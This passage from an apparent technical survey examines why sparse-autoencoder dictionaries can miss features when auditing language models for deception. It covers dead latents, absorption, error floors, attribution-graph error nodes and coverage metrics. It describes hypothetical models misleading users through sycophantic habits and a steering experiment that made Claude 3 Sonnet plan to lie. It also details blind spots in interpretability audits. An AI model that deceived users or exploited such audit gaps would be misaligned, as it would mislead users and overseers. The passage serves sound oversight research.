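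The choice of text mattered more than the choice of model. A dictionary trained on chat text with the base model, the version before chat training, captured the refusal direction better than the dictionary trained on the Pile with the chat model.

Kissane and colleagues studied one small model and trained one dictionary per dataset. A later test, in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), found a milder effect. It used Gemma Scope, a published set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. The dictionaries' reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the refusal direction, and further training on the same chatbot conversations raised this to 0.98. Even the best-scaled reconstruction misses about 26% of the direction's squared length at 0.86, and about 4% at 0.98. These figures cover all latents together, so they don't show whether any single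 latent represents refusal.

Language can cause the same problem. The dictionaries in *Gemma Scope* (2024) performed worst on a multilingual dataset, and the paper conjectures that this is because their training text was mostly English. An auditor who relies on them may therefore learn less about what a model does in other languages.

More latents might reduce such gaps, but changing the training text is more direct. Kissane and colleagues cite a report that adding synthetic text about biological weapons to the training mix produced more latents on that subject. This method requires someone to think of the subject first. For a model's own deception, it also requires examples of the model deceiving, and an auditor who had those would already know a good deal about that deception.

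Changing the model can also cause mismatches, even if the text stays the same. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) kept existing dictionaries fixed and removed up to half the weights from the models those dictionaries describe. Removing weights is a common way to make a model cheaper to run. They note that a reconstruction score can be 0.99 while 5% of latents behave incorrectly, if the others compensate. The middle layers were the most sensitive, and the Sonnet dictionaries come from a middle layer. An auditor can retrain the dictionary on the altered model, but has to know that the old one has stopped working.

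### Latents that die

The largest Sonnet dictionary lost 65% of its latents in training. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) explains how this happens. If a latent's match is negative on every training input, ReLU keeps its activity at zero. Small changes to its weights then don't affect the loss, so training stops adjusting it and the latent stays inactive permanently. The paper calls this failure feature starvation.

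Chaudhry and colleagues argue that latents die, meaning they stop activating on any input, partly because of geometry and not only because the data lack variety. When many directions in a dictionary are similar, a tiny change in the activation can change which of them give the best sparse description. A simple one-layer encoder can't reproduce such abrupt changes. To test this, they generated artificial activations from 1,024 known directions in 256 dimensions, with 16 present at a time. When the directions were unrelated, few latents died. When the directions shared a large common component, more than 95% of latents died in TopK, a standard design that lets only a fixed number of latents be active at once. About 41% still died in the design that Chaudhry and colleagues propose.

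These losses are probably larger than they would be in practice, because the experiments left out the usual methods for reviving dead latents. The result still suggests that closely related features are the hardest to separate. Features for white lies, fraud and evasion may well be closely related.

Dead latents are easy to count, but an auditor can't tell from the count which features they could have represented, or whether some of them are working latents that very rarely activate. A latent that is active on one token in 12 million has about a 43% chance of never activating in a sample of ten million tokens, so an auditor who discards every "dead" latent may discard some that work. Adding latents helps, but less than the increase in dictionary size suggests. The largest Sonnet dictionary had 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones.

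### Absorption

A latent can be alive and correctly labelled but still fail to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent fires on them instead. This is called absorption, and the standard example involves latents that detect a word's first letter.

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction $\mathbf{g}_S$ and the word "short" by a direction $\mathbf{g}_{\text{short}}$. Both have length one, and they are at right angles. The word "short" always involves both features, so its activation is $\mathbf{g}_S + \mathbf{g}_{\text{short}}$. To keep the example simple, let the activation for every other S-word be just $\mathbf{g}_S$. Two different dictionaries then reconstruct every word perfectly:

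| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of latent 1 | $\mathbf{g}_S$ | $\mathbf{g}_S$ |
| Direction of latent 2 | $\mathbf{g}_{\text{short}}$ | $\mathbf{g}_S + \mathbf{g}_{\text{short}}$ |
| Active on other S-words | latent 1 | latent 1 |
| Active on "short" | latents 1 and 2 | latent 2 only |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | $2\lambda$ | $\sqrt{2}\,\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$ |

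An auditor wants the separate latents, but absorption has the lower penalty. The encoder can easily produce absorption. If latent 1 responds to the pattern $\mathbf{g}_S - \mathbf{g}_{\text{short}}$, its match is 1 on other S-words and $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short".

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named the problem and reproduced it with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present.

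They then found a real case in a dictionary with about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 2B. For comparison, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from the activation along one direction, to detect words that start with S. Latent 6510 also detected these words fairly well. However, it did not activate on "short", although the probe detected the S and the model could spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", activated instead. Its direction aligned with the probe's only about a fifth as much as latent 6510's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

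Switching off latent 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from the latent's direction and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. So the model was using the information that "short" starts with S, but in the dictionary that information was part of a latent for one word.

Latent 6510 would look good to an auditor, because the passages that activate it all fit its label. A latent for deception could fail in the same way. If the dictionary also had a latent for insider trading, the deception latent might not activate on deception that involves insider trading, and the insider trading latent's label might not mention deception. Chanin and colleagues warn that absorption matters most when someone needs a latent to track every instance of a behaviour such as deception.

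They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They think their count is probably too low because it includes only cases in which the main latent does not activate at all and one other latent clearly takes its place. Absorption was more common in larger dictionaries, which have a greater number of specific latents that can replace the main one. This may partly explain why sensitivity fell as dictionary size increased in Tian and colleagues' experiments.

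Changes in design help more than changes in size. A Matryoshka dictionary consists of nested groups of latents, and training requires each group, from smallest to largest, to reconstruct the activation by itself. If a general latent in the smallest group doesn't fire on cases covered by a specific latent outside it, that group's reconstruction gets worse. Of the seven designs that Karvonen and colleagues compared, this one had the least absorption. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a version with ten groups instead of five reduced absorption slightly further but was significantly worse at preserving the model's predictions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) concludes that the design doesn't fully solve the problems of sparse autoencoders.

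*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lets a specific latent be active only when its assigned general latent is active too. The paper reports that this design matches or beats the best existing ones on absorption at many sizes. However, the assignments are learned during training and may be poor. If a general latent is inactive when it should be active, the specific latents assigned to it can't be active either.

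Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for the opposite loss, in which specific features disappear into a general one. Suppose $k$ related features are present at once, such as apple, banana and pear, and each consists of a shared direction of length one plus a part of its own of length $\alpha$. Let $\lambda$ now be a fixed penalty for each active latent. Separate latents reconstruct the activation exactly at a cost of $\lambda k$. A single latent for "fruit" costs only $\lambda$ but leaves a squared error of $\alpha^2 k$. The single latent is cheaper when

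$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5 for two features and about 0.33 for four. Features that often occur together and differ little are therefore the most likely to merge. An auditor might see a latent for dishonesty but not be able to tell which kind. A larger dictionary doesn't change this comparison, because the sparsity penalty depends on how many latents are active, not how many exist.

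Zhang and colleagues trained dictionaries on artificial data, and in 12 of 16 settings the dictionaries switched close to the predicted point. In the other four, they kept the general latent alongside specific ones, an outcome the simple comparison leaves out. The evidence from a real language model, Pythia-160M, is less direct. It shows that the directions in the dictionary vary across families of concepts as the theory predicts, but not that any particular feature went missing.

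### Features that are not one direction in one layer

A latent has only one direction, so it poorly represents features that don't lie along a single direction. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite plausible that some features lie on curved, higher-dimensional surfaces, and Chanin and colleagues cite work by Engels and others on features that are not one-dimensional.

Suppose a model represents the day of the week as a point on a circle. Seven latents could cover the circle, each active when the point lies within about 26 degrees of its direction. The auditor would find what looks like one latent per day and might never notice the circle, or that the model counts days by moving around it. A larger dictionary would only divide the circle into smaller arcs.

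A feature may also depend on how two other features combine. Suppose a model has one direction for "this claim is true" and another for "I am asserting this claim", and not asserting the claim means denying it. The model lies when exactly one of the two directions is present. No single latent can detect this, because each direction changes the latent's match with the activation by a fixed amount. The match values in the two lying cases therefore have the same sum as those in the two honest cases, so the lying cases can't both be above a threshold while the honest cases are both below it. Two latents, one for each kind of lie, could together detect lying. But latents for the two underlying directions already reconstruct the activation, so training may never produce the two that detect lies.

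Features without a linear representation can seem more common than they are. Chanin and colleagues recount that researchers first used nonlinear probes to read the board state from a network trained on the game Othello. Neel Nanda later showed that the network also represented the board linearly.

A feature can also extend over several layers, since nothing in training forces a model to compute it in one place. In their work on Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by studying the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output. By the middle of the network, this total already combines the parts of a feature that earlier layers contributed. But if later layers contribute the rest, a dictionary for the middle layer can capture only a fragment, which an auditor may be unable to interpret. Adding latents at that layer doesn't help, because the model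 has not yet computed the missing parts. The researchers considered the problem very fundamental and did not know how to solve it.

### Behaviour that no feature stands for

Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, raised a deeper objection in 2024. Smith accepts that networks represent many things as directions, but thinks they probably also act on things they don't represent this way. If so, even a perfect list of features could omit the cause of a behaviour.

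Smith uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explicit and tacit representations. An explicit representation is a part of a system that stands for something, as a cell in a spreadsheet can stand for a price. A tacit representation is only a pattern in how the system behaves. A chess player might look up a rule for how knights move and apply it, or might have habits that together always produce legal knight moves, with no part that stands for the rule. A system can't rely on explicit rules alone, because something has to apply them, and if that always took another rule, the process would never end.

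Smith's clearest example is the chess program AlphaZero. Suppose it chooses one move over another because it has searched many possible continuations. The choice must appear somewhere in the program, but the reasons for it may exist only in the search as a whole. Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of this kind inside a language model, but the example shows that a system can act on reasons it doesn't represent. Many animals likewise behave as if trying to maximise their reproductive success, although nothing in them represents that goal.

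A language model could mislead people in the same way. Suppose training has rewarded it for pleasing users, and it has picked up many small habits, such as leaving out awkward results, agreeing with the user's guesses and rounding figures in a favourable direction. Together these habits mislead the user, but there may be no direction for misleading. A dictionary for this model could be complete in the sense defined earlier, with a latent for every feature, and an auditor could find every latent harmless and still miss that the model misleads users. A larger dictionary would not help. Smith's argument also weakens one common reason for thinking that features are missing, because a model that can name every London borough need not have a direction for each.

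One can reply that deliberate deception is hard to carry out tacitly. A model that lies about the same fact in many conversations has to keep what it believes separate from what it says and keep its false answers consistent. Many later computations would need this information, and a variable that all of them can read would supply it efficiently. Smith allows that a decision, unlike the reasons for it, presumably has to be explicit at some point.

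Some evidence supports this reply. The internal-conflict latent from the forgotten-word test is a linear reading of the activation with a cut-off at zero. In the same test, forcing a different latent, for openness and honesty, was also enough to make the model answer truthfully. When Templeton and colleagues forced a latent for secrecy to five times its normal maximum, the model planned in its written reasoning to lie to the user. Researchers also found a direction for refusal using a few dozen pairs of prompts, even though refusal could have been a loose set of habits.

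This evidence shows that some states related to deception have a direction, but not that every misleading answer depends on one. Forcing a latent can show that it is enough to cause a lie, but the model might lie without it too. Templeton and colleagues typically had to push latents beyond their normal range to get interesting results, so these experiments are also a poor guide to what the latents do in ordinary use. And the reply covers only deception that requires the model to keep track of the truth. A model with the habits described above could mislead its users without representing anything as a secret. Smith therefore thinks that looking for explicit representations may be useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour, but that a guarantee based on a list of features needs the much stronger assumption that nothing important is tacit.

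## What the unexplained part of the activations reveals

When a dictionary has no latent for a feature, the feature's contribution to the activation usually ends up in the reconstruction error. Computing this error requires no labels or list of concepts to look for, so the error can provide evidence about features nobody has thought of.

### Two measures of reconstruction

The fraction of variance unexplained compares the dictionary's error with that of a trivial guess:

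$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}\rVert_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is the average activation. A dictionary that always returned the average would score 1, and a perfect one would score 0. Templeton and colleagues reported in 2024 that each of their dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance, which leaves up to 35% unexplained.

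The second measure is how much the missing part matters to the model. A researcher replaces the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, runs the later layers as usual, and records how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Many papers report this as the share of "loss recovered", relative to a baseline in which the activations are all set to zero. Suppose the model's normal loss is 2.0, setting the activations to zero raises it to 12.0, and using the reconstructions raises it to only 2.18. The dictionary then recovers 98.2% of the loss.

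That percentage can be misleading because replacing activations with zeros does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2%. But when they substituted its reconstructions for the original activations, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with about 10% as much computation.

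Both measures are reasonable starting points because if they were zero on every input, the reconstruction would lose nothing from the activations and the later layers would behave exactly as before. But a zero wouldn't prove that the dictionary is complete, since absorption can occur even with perfect reconstruction. A large error doesn't prove that features are missing either, since some of it could be noise.

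### Why an average cannot certify

Suppose a feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens and carries a share $r$ of the variance on those tokens. If the tokens are otherwise typical, leaving the feature out raises the unexplained fraction by

$$\Delta\mathrm{FVU} \approx p\,r$$

Missing a feature that is active on one token in ten million and carries 10% of the variance there adds $10^{-7} \times 0.1 = 10^{-8}$ to a dictionary's unexplained fraction. The Sonnet dictionaries' unexplained fraction of up to 0.35 is 35 million times as large. Missing a million such features would add only one percentage point.

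Nobody could measure such a small change anyway. A typical test uses 250,000 tokens and has about a 2.5% chance of including even one on which the feature is active. The loss measure has the same weakness. If the omission raised the model's loss by 5 on the one token in 10 million where the feature is active, the average loss would rise by 0.0000005.

A dictionary can explain most of the variance in the activations on average and still miss a rare feature for deception. A poor average is more informative, because an unexplained third of the variance leaves room for many missing features, but the auditor still needs to know what that third consists of.

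### The error floor

If missing features were the whole problem, the error should keep falling towards zero as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries of many sizes on GPT-4 and found that a formula with a floor fitted the results substantially better. With $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active at a time, their formula for the error as a share of the variance is

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-0.017-0.042\ln k} + e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}$$

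The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second doesn't depend on $n$, so adding latents can't reduce the error below it. For 16 million latents with 32 active, the first term is about 0.10 and the second about 0.20. Two thirds of the remaining error would then persist no matter how many latents one added, and halving the other third would take about 70 times as many latents.

Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure that a few directions at a time can't reproduce, with plain noise as the extreme case. An auditor could safely ignore such noise. The floor falls when $k$, the number of latents that may be active at once, is raised, so it depends partly on $k$ and not only on the model.

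Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, looked for a cause of the unexplained part in the shape of the activations. A sum of a few fixed directions can only cover a flat region, so if activations lie on a curved surface, the approximation error grows with the curvature. They built 150 artificial surfaces and trained dictionaries on each. The dictionaries reconstructed exactly flat surfaces almost perfectly, and on the others, curvature was the best predictor of the error left by the largest dictionary.

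There is less evidence from real models. Zaher and colleagues analysed 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries for two sizes of Gemma 2, but only six layers had dictionaries in enough sizes to estimate a floor. Within each model, the layers with more strongly curved activations had higher floors, a pattern they call suggestive. They leave open whether an infinitely large dictionary would still have a floor.

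If curvature is the cause, some of the floor comes from features that the dictionary represents, but only roughly. An auditor would worry less about these than about features with no latent at all, but the total error can't distinguish the two.

### Splitting the error into parts

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found a way to divide the error $\mathbf{e} = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}$. The method relies on the simple form of the error that a missing feature leaves. Suppose an activation is $a_1\mathbf{g}_1 + a_2\mathbf{g}_2 + a_3\mathbf{g}_3$, where the three directions are orthogonal unit vectors, and the dictionary lacks only $\mathbf{g}_3$. The error is then $a_3\mathbf{g}_3 = \mathbf{g}_3\mathbf{g}_3^{\top}\mathbf{x}$, so the fixed matrix $\mathbf{g}_3\mathbf{g}_3^{\top}$ recovers it from the activation on every input. No fixed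 matrix does this for errors made by the encoder, such as when a latent stays off because its feature is weak.

The procedure has four steps:

1. They ran Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens. They discarded the first 200 tokens of each, which are easier to reconstruct, and computed the errors of published dictionaries on the remaining 247,000 or so.
2. On 150,000 of these tokens they fitted the matrix $\mathbf{B}$ for which $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}$ best predicts $\mathbf{e}$, and tested it on the rest.
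3. They called $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}$ the linear error and the remainder, $\mathbf{e} - \mathbf{B}\mathbf{x}$, the nonlinear error.
4. They compared dictionaries of different sizes with about the same number of active latents, and extended the trends to larger sizes.

The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the dictionary. The share was lower for larger dictionaries, as expected if they miss fewer features. $\mathbf{B}$ appears to do more than correct for reconstructions that are too short. The Gemma dictionaries' reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the activations, but if $\mathbf{B}$ corrected only for that, the predicted error would point in nearly the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

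The size of the error was easier to predict. A linear function of the activation explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length, and it explained the least in the first and last few layers.

In the middle layers the nonlinear error stayed about constant as dictionaries grew, while the total fell towards a floor. If $E(n)$ is the unexplained fraction with $n$ latents, $E_\infty$ the estimated floor and $N$ the nonlinear part, the total divides into three:

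$$E(n) = \underbrace{E(n) - E_\infty}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{E_\infty - N}_{\text{other linear error}} + \underbrace{N}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

Each part would call for a different response from an auditor.

| Part of the error | What it may contain | What an auditor could do |
|---|---|---|
| Absent features | Directions that a larger dictionary would learn | Add latents or more relevant text |
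| Other linear error | Signals spread over many dimensions at once | Model them separately, without requiring sparsity |
| Nonlinear error | Wrong activity in existing latents, or structure that no single direction represents | Change the design of the dictionary |

The nonlinear error affects the model's predictions, so an auditor can't dismiss it as noise. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear error back to the reconstructions, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the error added. A better method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so a weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error.

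The split is less clean than the equation suggests. Engels and colleagues found that the nonlinear part was constant only in middle layers. In the other layers they examined, it seemed to fall somewhat as dictionary size increased, though few dictionaries were available there. The floor is also an extrapolation.

More seriously, the method can misclassify missing features as nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues tested it on artificial activations of known composition. When they built the activations from a real dictionary's latents, the estimates closely matched the amounts of noise they had added. When they used 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, the method failed because the matrix couldn't account for all of the error, even though the error came only from features they had removed. In a layer with superposition, missing directions overlap with learned ones, so no matrix can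 extract the missing directions without also including some of the learned ones. A small "absent features" part is therefore weak evidence that few features are absent.

Engels and colleagues also found that multiplying a small dictionary's squared error on each token by one constant predicted a large dictionary's squared error well. The large dictionaries therefore mostly failed on the same tokens as the small ones, so training a second, larger dictionary doesn't give an auditor an independent check. If the first poorly reconstructs the activations just before a lie, the second probably will too.

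### Dictionaries for a single subject

If much of the linear error consists of missing features, that error should shrink when a dictionary has fewer subjects to cover. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) tested this by training dictionaries for Gemma 2 on about 195,000 clinical questions and answers (roughly 50 million tokens) and comparing them with the general-purpose Gemma Scope dictionaries.

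The clinical dictionaries explained about 15–20% more of the variance than the general dictionaries at every level of sparsity. The activation also predicted less of their error, in both direction and size. O'Neill and colleagues describe the remaining error as smaller but more purely nonlinear. This is consistent with the general dictionaries having left out medical features that a dictionary of ordinary size can learn.

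Their results don't support their further conclusion that dictionaries of a reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires. A feature that is active on one token in ten million would occur about five times in their training text, and leaving it out would hardly change any of their measurements. They also describe only one collection of clinical text for training and evaluation, so part of the advantage may come from testing on familiar material.

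The approach would suit an audit of a model that only answers medical questions, since the completeness claim would then cover a narrow range of inputs $X$. It helps less with a general assistant, which could deceive its users on any subject.

### Error nodes in attribution graphs

An auditor may also want to know how much the dictionary misses in a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure this. The method traces how a model gets from a prompt to its next token, and includes the reconstruction errors as part of the explanation.

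Each layer of a language model contains an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the perceptrons with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of the transcoder's latents reads the activation at one layer and helps reconstruct the perceptrons' outputs in that layer and all later ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller model with 18 layers, a version with 10 million latents had an error of 11.5%.

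These errors add up when every layer uses reconstructions. In the smaller model, the version with replaced perceptrons chose the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts. To study a prompt, the researchers therefore add the missing part back at each layer and token, which makes the outputs match exactly. The resulting attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the possible outputs and the added corrections (called error nodes). Its edges show how strongly one node directly affects another.

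An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows how it affects later nodes but not what produced it or what it represents. If the dictionary lacks a feature that the model used on this prompt, that feature's effect is likely to come from error nodes.

Two scores measure how much of the graph depends on them. Both start from a table $A$, in which $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s total input that comes directly from node $s$, ignoring signs. The total influence of one node on another, over paths of every length, is then

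$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output. Every path traced backwards ends at either a token or an error node, so the rest of the influence comes from error nodes:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{s\,\in\,\text{tokens}} B_{\text{output},\,s}$$

The completeness score gives partial credit. It asks of each node what share of its direct input comes from something other than an error node, and averages the answers, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more:

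$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t w_t\,(1-\varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $w_t$ is node $t$'s influence on the output, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from error nodes. The output itself is included with weight 1.

Suppose the output depends on one latent, that latent depends on a second, and the second depends on a token in the prompt. If 20% of the input at each of these three steps comes from an error node, the completeness score is 0.80. The replacement score is lower, $0.8^3 \approx 0.51$, because it counts only paths that contain no error nodes.

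Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for an example prompt on the smaller model. They compare the cross-layer transcoder with a set of per-layer transcoders, which each reconstruct a single layer.

| Dictionary, 10 million latents | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The completeness scores are almost equal, so the large gap in replacement scores probably comes from longer paths. On another prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence on this output started at error nodes.

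The graph a person reads is even less complete, because researchers remove the less important nodes to make it legible. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness score of 0.70.

These scores are useful to an auditor mainly because they don't average over millions of tokens. A feature that is active once in ten million tokens can account for most of the error on the one prompt where the model uses it. But each score describes the computation on one prompt, not the whole dictionary. An auditor can learn how much of a suspicious answer the latents explain, but high scores on a thousand harmless prompts reveal little about a feature that none of them activates. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. If deception works by changing where the model attends,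 even a graph without error nodes could leave out the cause.

### Inspecting the error itself

An auditor can also search the error for a particular concept. The usual tool would be a linear probe trained on error vectors from passages with and without the concept. If the probe can separate the two sets, the part of the activation that the dictionary failed to reproduce contains information about the concept.

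If a probe detects a concept in the reconstruction errors, the dictionary may still have a latent for it. If that latent reproduces only 90% of the feature's strength, the other 10% stays in the error, pointing in the same direction, and a probe may well detect it. The auditor should therefore train a second probe on the reconstructions. If only the probe on the errors works, the dictionary has probably missed the concept. Both probes require the auditor to have thought of the concept and collected examples of it.

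Intervening on the model gives a different kind of evidence. When Templeton and colleagues changed a latent's activity in Sonnet, they changed only the reconstruction and added the original error back, so whatever the error contained could still affect the model. If a model still lies after an auditor has switched off every latent related to lying, the error may contain the cause. The auditor could remove the error too and see whether the lying stops. But removing the error makes a model worse in general, as the GPT-4 result shows, so an end to the lying would not prove that the error contained its cause.

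Training another dictionary on the errors requires no list of concepts. Engels and colleagues did this for one dictionary of about 16,000 latents, training separate dictionaries on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error. The new dictionaries left 54% of the linear error and 59% of the nonlinear error unexplained, and the latents for the linear part were about five percentage points more interpretable than those for the nonlinear part. This method can evidently recover some of what the first dictionary missed, but a very rare feature would probably escape the new dictionaries too.

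An alarm that goes off when the error on a single token is unusually large can detect rare missing features better than the average error can. The missing feature from the earlier calculation adds only 0.00000001 to the average, but it adds ten percentage points on the token where it is active. It is still difficult to distinguish those ten points from the ordinary variation in error between tokens.

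Suppose the dictionary leaves 35% of the variance unexplained on a typical token, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points and a bell-shaped distribution. An alarm set at 45% would catch the feature about half the time. It would also go off on 16% of ordinary tokens, or 1.6 million false alarms in ten million tokens.

Engels and colleagues found that the error's size is predictable, which could make the alarm much more precise. If a linear readout explains 90% of the variance in the error's size, the standard deviation around the prediction falls from 10 points to $\sqrt{0.1} \times 10 \approx 3.2$. An alarm set ten points above the prediction would still catch the feature half the time, but with about 8,000 false alarms instead of 1.6 million. The readout must be trained on text in which the feature is rare or absent, or it will predict the larger error that the feature causes.

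The figure of eight thousand is probably optimistic. Zaher and colleagues found a few activations in every layer that were large enough to distort their averages, and they excluded these from their measurements. An alarm would have to include them, because one of them might come from the token that matters. Unfamiliar languages and odd formatting could also set off the alarm, and the size of an error doesn't distinguish them from deception.

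The alarm can also miss absorbed features, and deception that no feature represents, because neither has to leave an unusual error.

Signals other than the size of the error may help. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trains a classifier on the structure of attribution graphs to recognise incorrect steps in a model's written reasoning. The structure was highly predictive of mistakes, which suggests that a faulty computation can be detected even when nobody has interpreted its parts. But the patterns that indicated mistakes differed greatly between kinds of reasoning task. A classifier for deception would therefore probably need examples of the model deceiving, and might miss kinds of deception not among them.

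## Checking a dictionary against a list of known concepts

The size of the reconstruction error doesn't show which concepts a dictionary lacks. An auditor with a list of concepts can test for each one by collecting examples of it and looking for a latent that picks them out. The dictionary's coverage is the share of listed concepts that have such a latent.

### How to measure coverage

The check has five steps:

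1. Write down a list of concepts.
2. For each concept, collect inputs that contain it and similar inputs that don't.
3. Run the model on all of them and record the activity of every latent.
4. Find the latent that best separates the two groups.
5. Count the concept as covered if the separation reaches a threshold chosen in advance.

A common measure of separation is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a latent is more active on a random example of the concept than on a random non-example, with ties counting half. A latent unrelated to the concept scores about 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1. Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026), in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use it to define a dictionary's "unique coverage":

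$$\mathrm{UCov}_\tau = \Big|\big\{\,c : \max_i\, \max(A_{ic},\, 1 - A_{ic}) \ge \tau \,\big\}\Big|$$

Here $A_{ic}$ is the AUROC of latent $i$ for concept $c$, and $\tau$ is the threshold. The formula counts the concepts for which at least one latent reaches $\tau$. Because of the inner maximum, a concept also counts if a latent is reliably silent on it and active elsewhere.

Benson and colleagues mostly report coverage at $\tau = 0.60$, which is a low standard for an audit. Suppose a latent is active on a share $s$ of the examples and never on anything else. If we compare a random example with a random non-example, the latent ranks them correctly with probability $s$ and otherwise ties, so

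$$A = s + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - s) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + s)$$

This reaches 0.60 when $s$ is only 0.2, so a concept can count as covered when its best latent misses 80% of the cases. Requiring a latent of this kind to catch 95% of them would take a threshold of 0.975.

The AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare the concept is. Suppose ten passages in a million contain a certain kind of fraud, and a latent is active on nine of the ten and on 1% of the rest. Its AUROC is about 0.95, but an auditor who followed up every activation would read about 10,000 irrelevant passages to find the nine that contain fraud.

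When the sample is small, a latent can also match the concept by chance, because the check takes the best of many latents. Suppose 1,000 latents are each active on half of all passages, for reasons unrelated to the concept. With five examples and five non-examples, each latent has a 1 in 1,024 chance of separating them perfectly, so there is a 62% chance that at least one does. Choosing the latent on one set of examples and scoring it on another avoids this problem.

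### The London boroughs

Templeton and colleagues used human judgement instead of a numerical threshold in their 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet then wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label specifically named the concept, or some part of it, as the main thing the latent responds to. A label about mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman would fail, but with "especially" in place of "such as", it would just pass.

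Coverage rose with dictionary size, but the largest dictionary still had clear gaps. It had features for about 60% of the London boroughs, or roughly 19 of 32, although Sonnet could name tens of streets in many of them.

The 60% figure depends on the labels as well as the dictionary. Up to 300 latents were active on a typical token, so a borough's latent could have ranked sixth or lower, or its label could have mentioned only London. Either would make coverage look too low. Coverage could also look too high, because a latent for one neighbourhood would count for its whole borough, and a single prompt can't show whether a latent responds to the borough in other contexts. An auditor who needs a reliable detector should probably treat 60% as an overestimate.

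The missing 40% also doesn't prove that the dictionary lost something, because the model may not have a separate direction for each borough in the middle layer. Finding out requires testing the activations themselves.

### The same test on raw activations

Benson and colleagues made this comparison on AlphaEarth rather than on a language model. AlphaEarth turns a year of satellite images into 64 numbers for every ten-metre square of land. They took their list of concepts from published maps, which gave them 159 classes of land cover, soil, climate and so on. For each class, they sampled up to 2,500 squares that belonged to it and the same number that didn't.

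They scored the 64 raw numbers, the principal components (the directions along which the data vary most), and three kinds of sparse autoencoder with 1,024 latents each. They also scored two dictionaries with random directions, one with a trained encoder and one without.

| Representation | Covered at 0.60 | Covered at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw embedding | 151 | 147 |
| Principal components | 153 | 143 |
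| Matryoshka autoencoder | 146 | 126 |
| BatchTopK autoencoder | 140 | 116 |
| ReLU autoencoder | 111 | 87 |
| Random directions, trained encoder | 129 | 110 |
| Random directions, untrained encoder | 120 | 88 |

The BatchTopK autoencoder covers 140 of the 159 classes, but the principal components cover 153, so at least 13 classes that a single direction can detect have no adequate latent. The embedding may lack the information needed to detect the six classes that the principal components also miss, so an auditor shouldn't automatically blame the dictionary for those.

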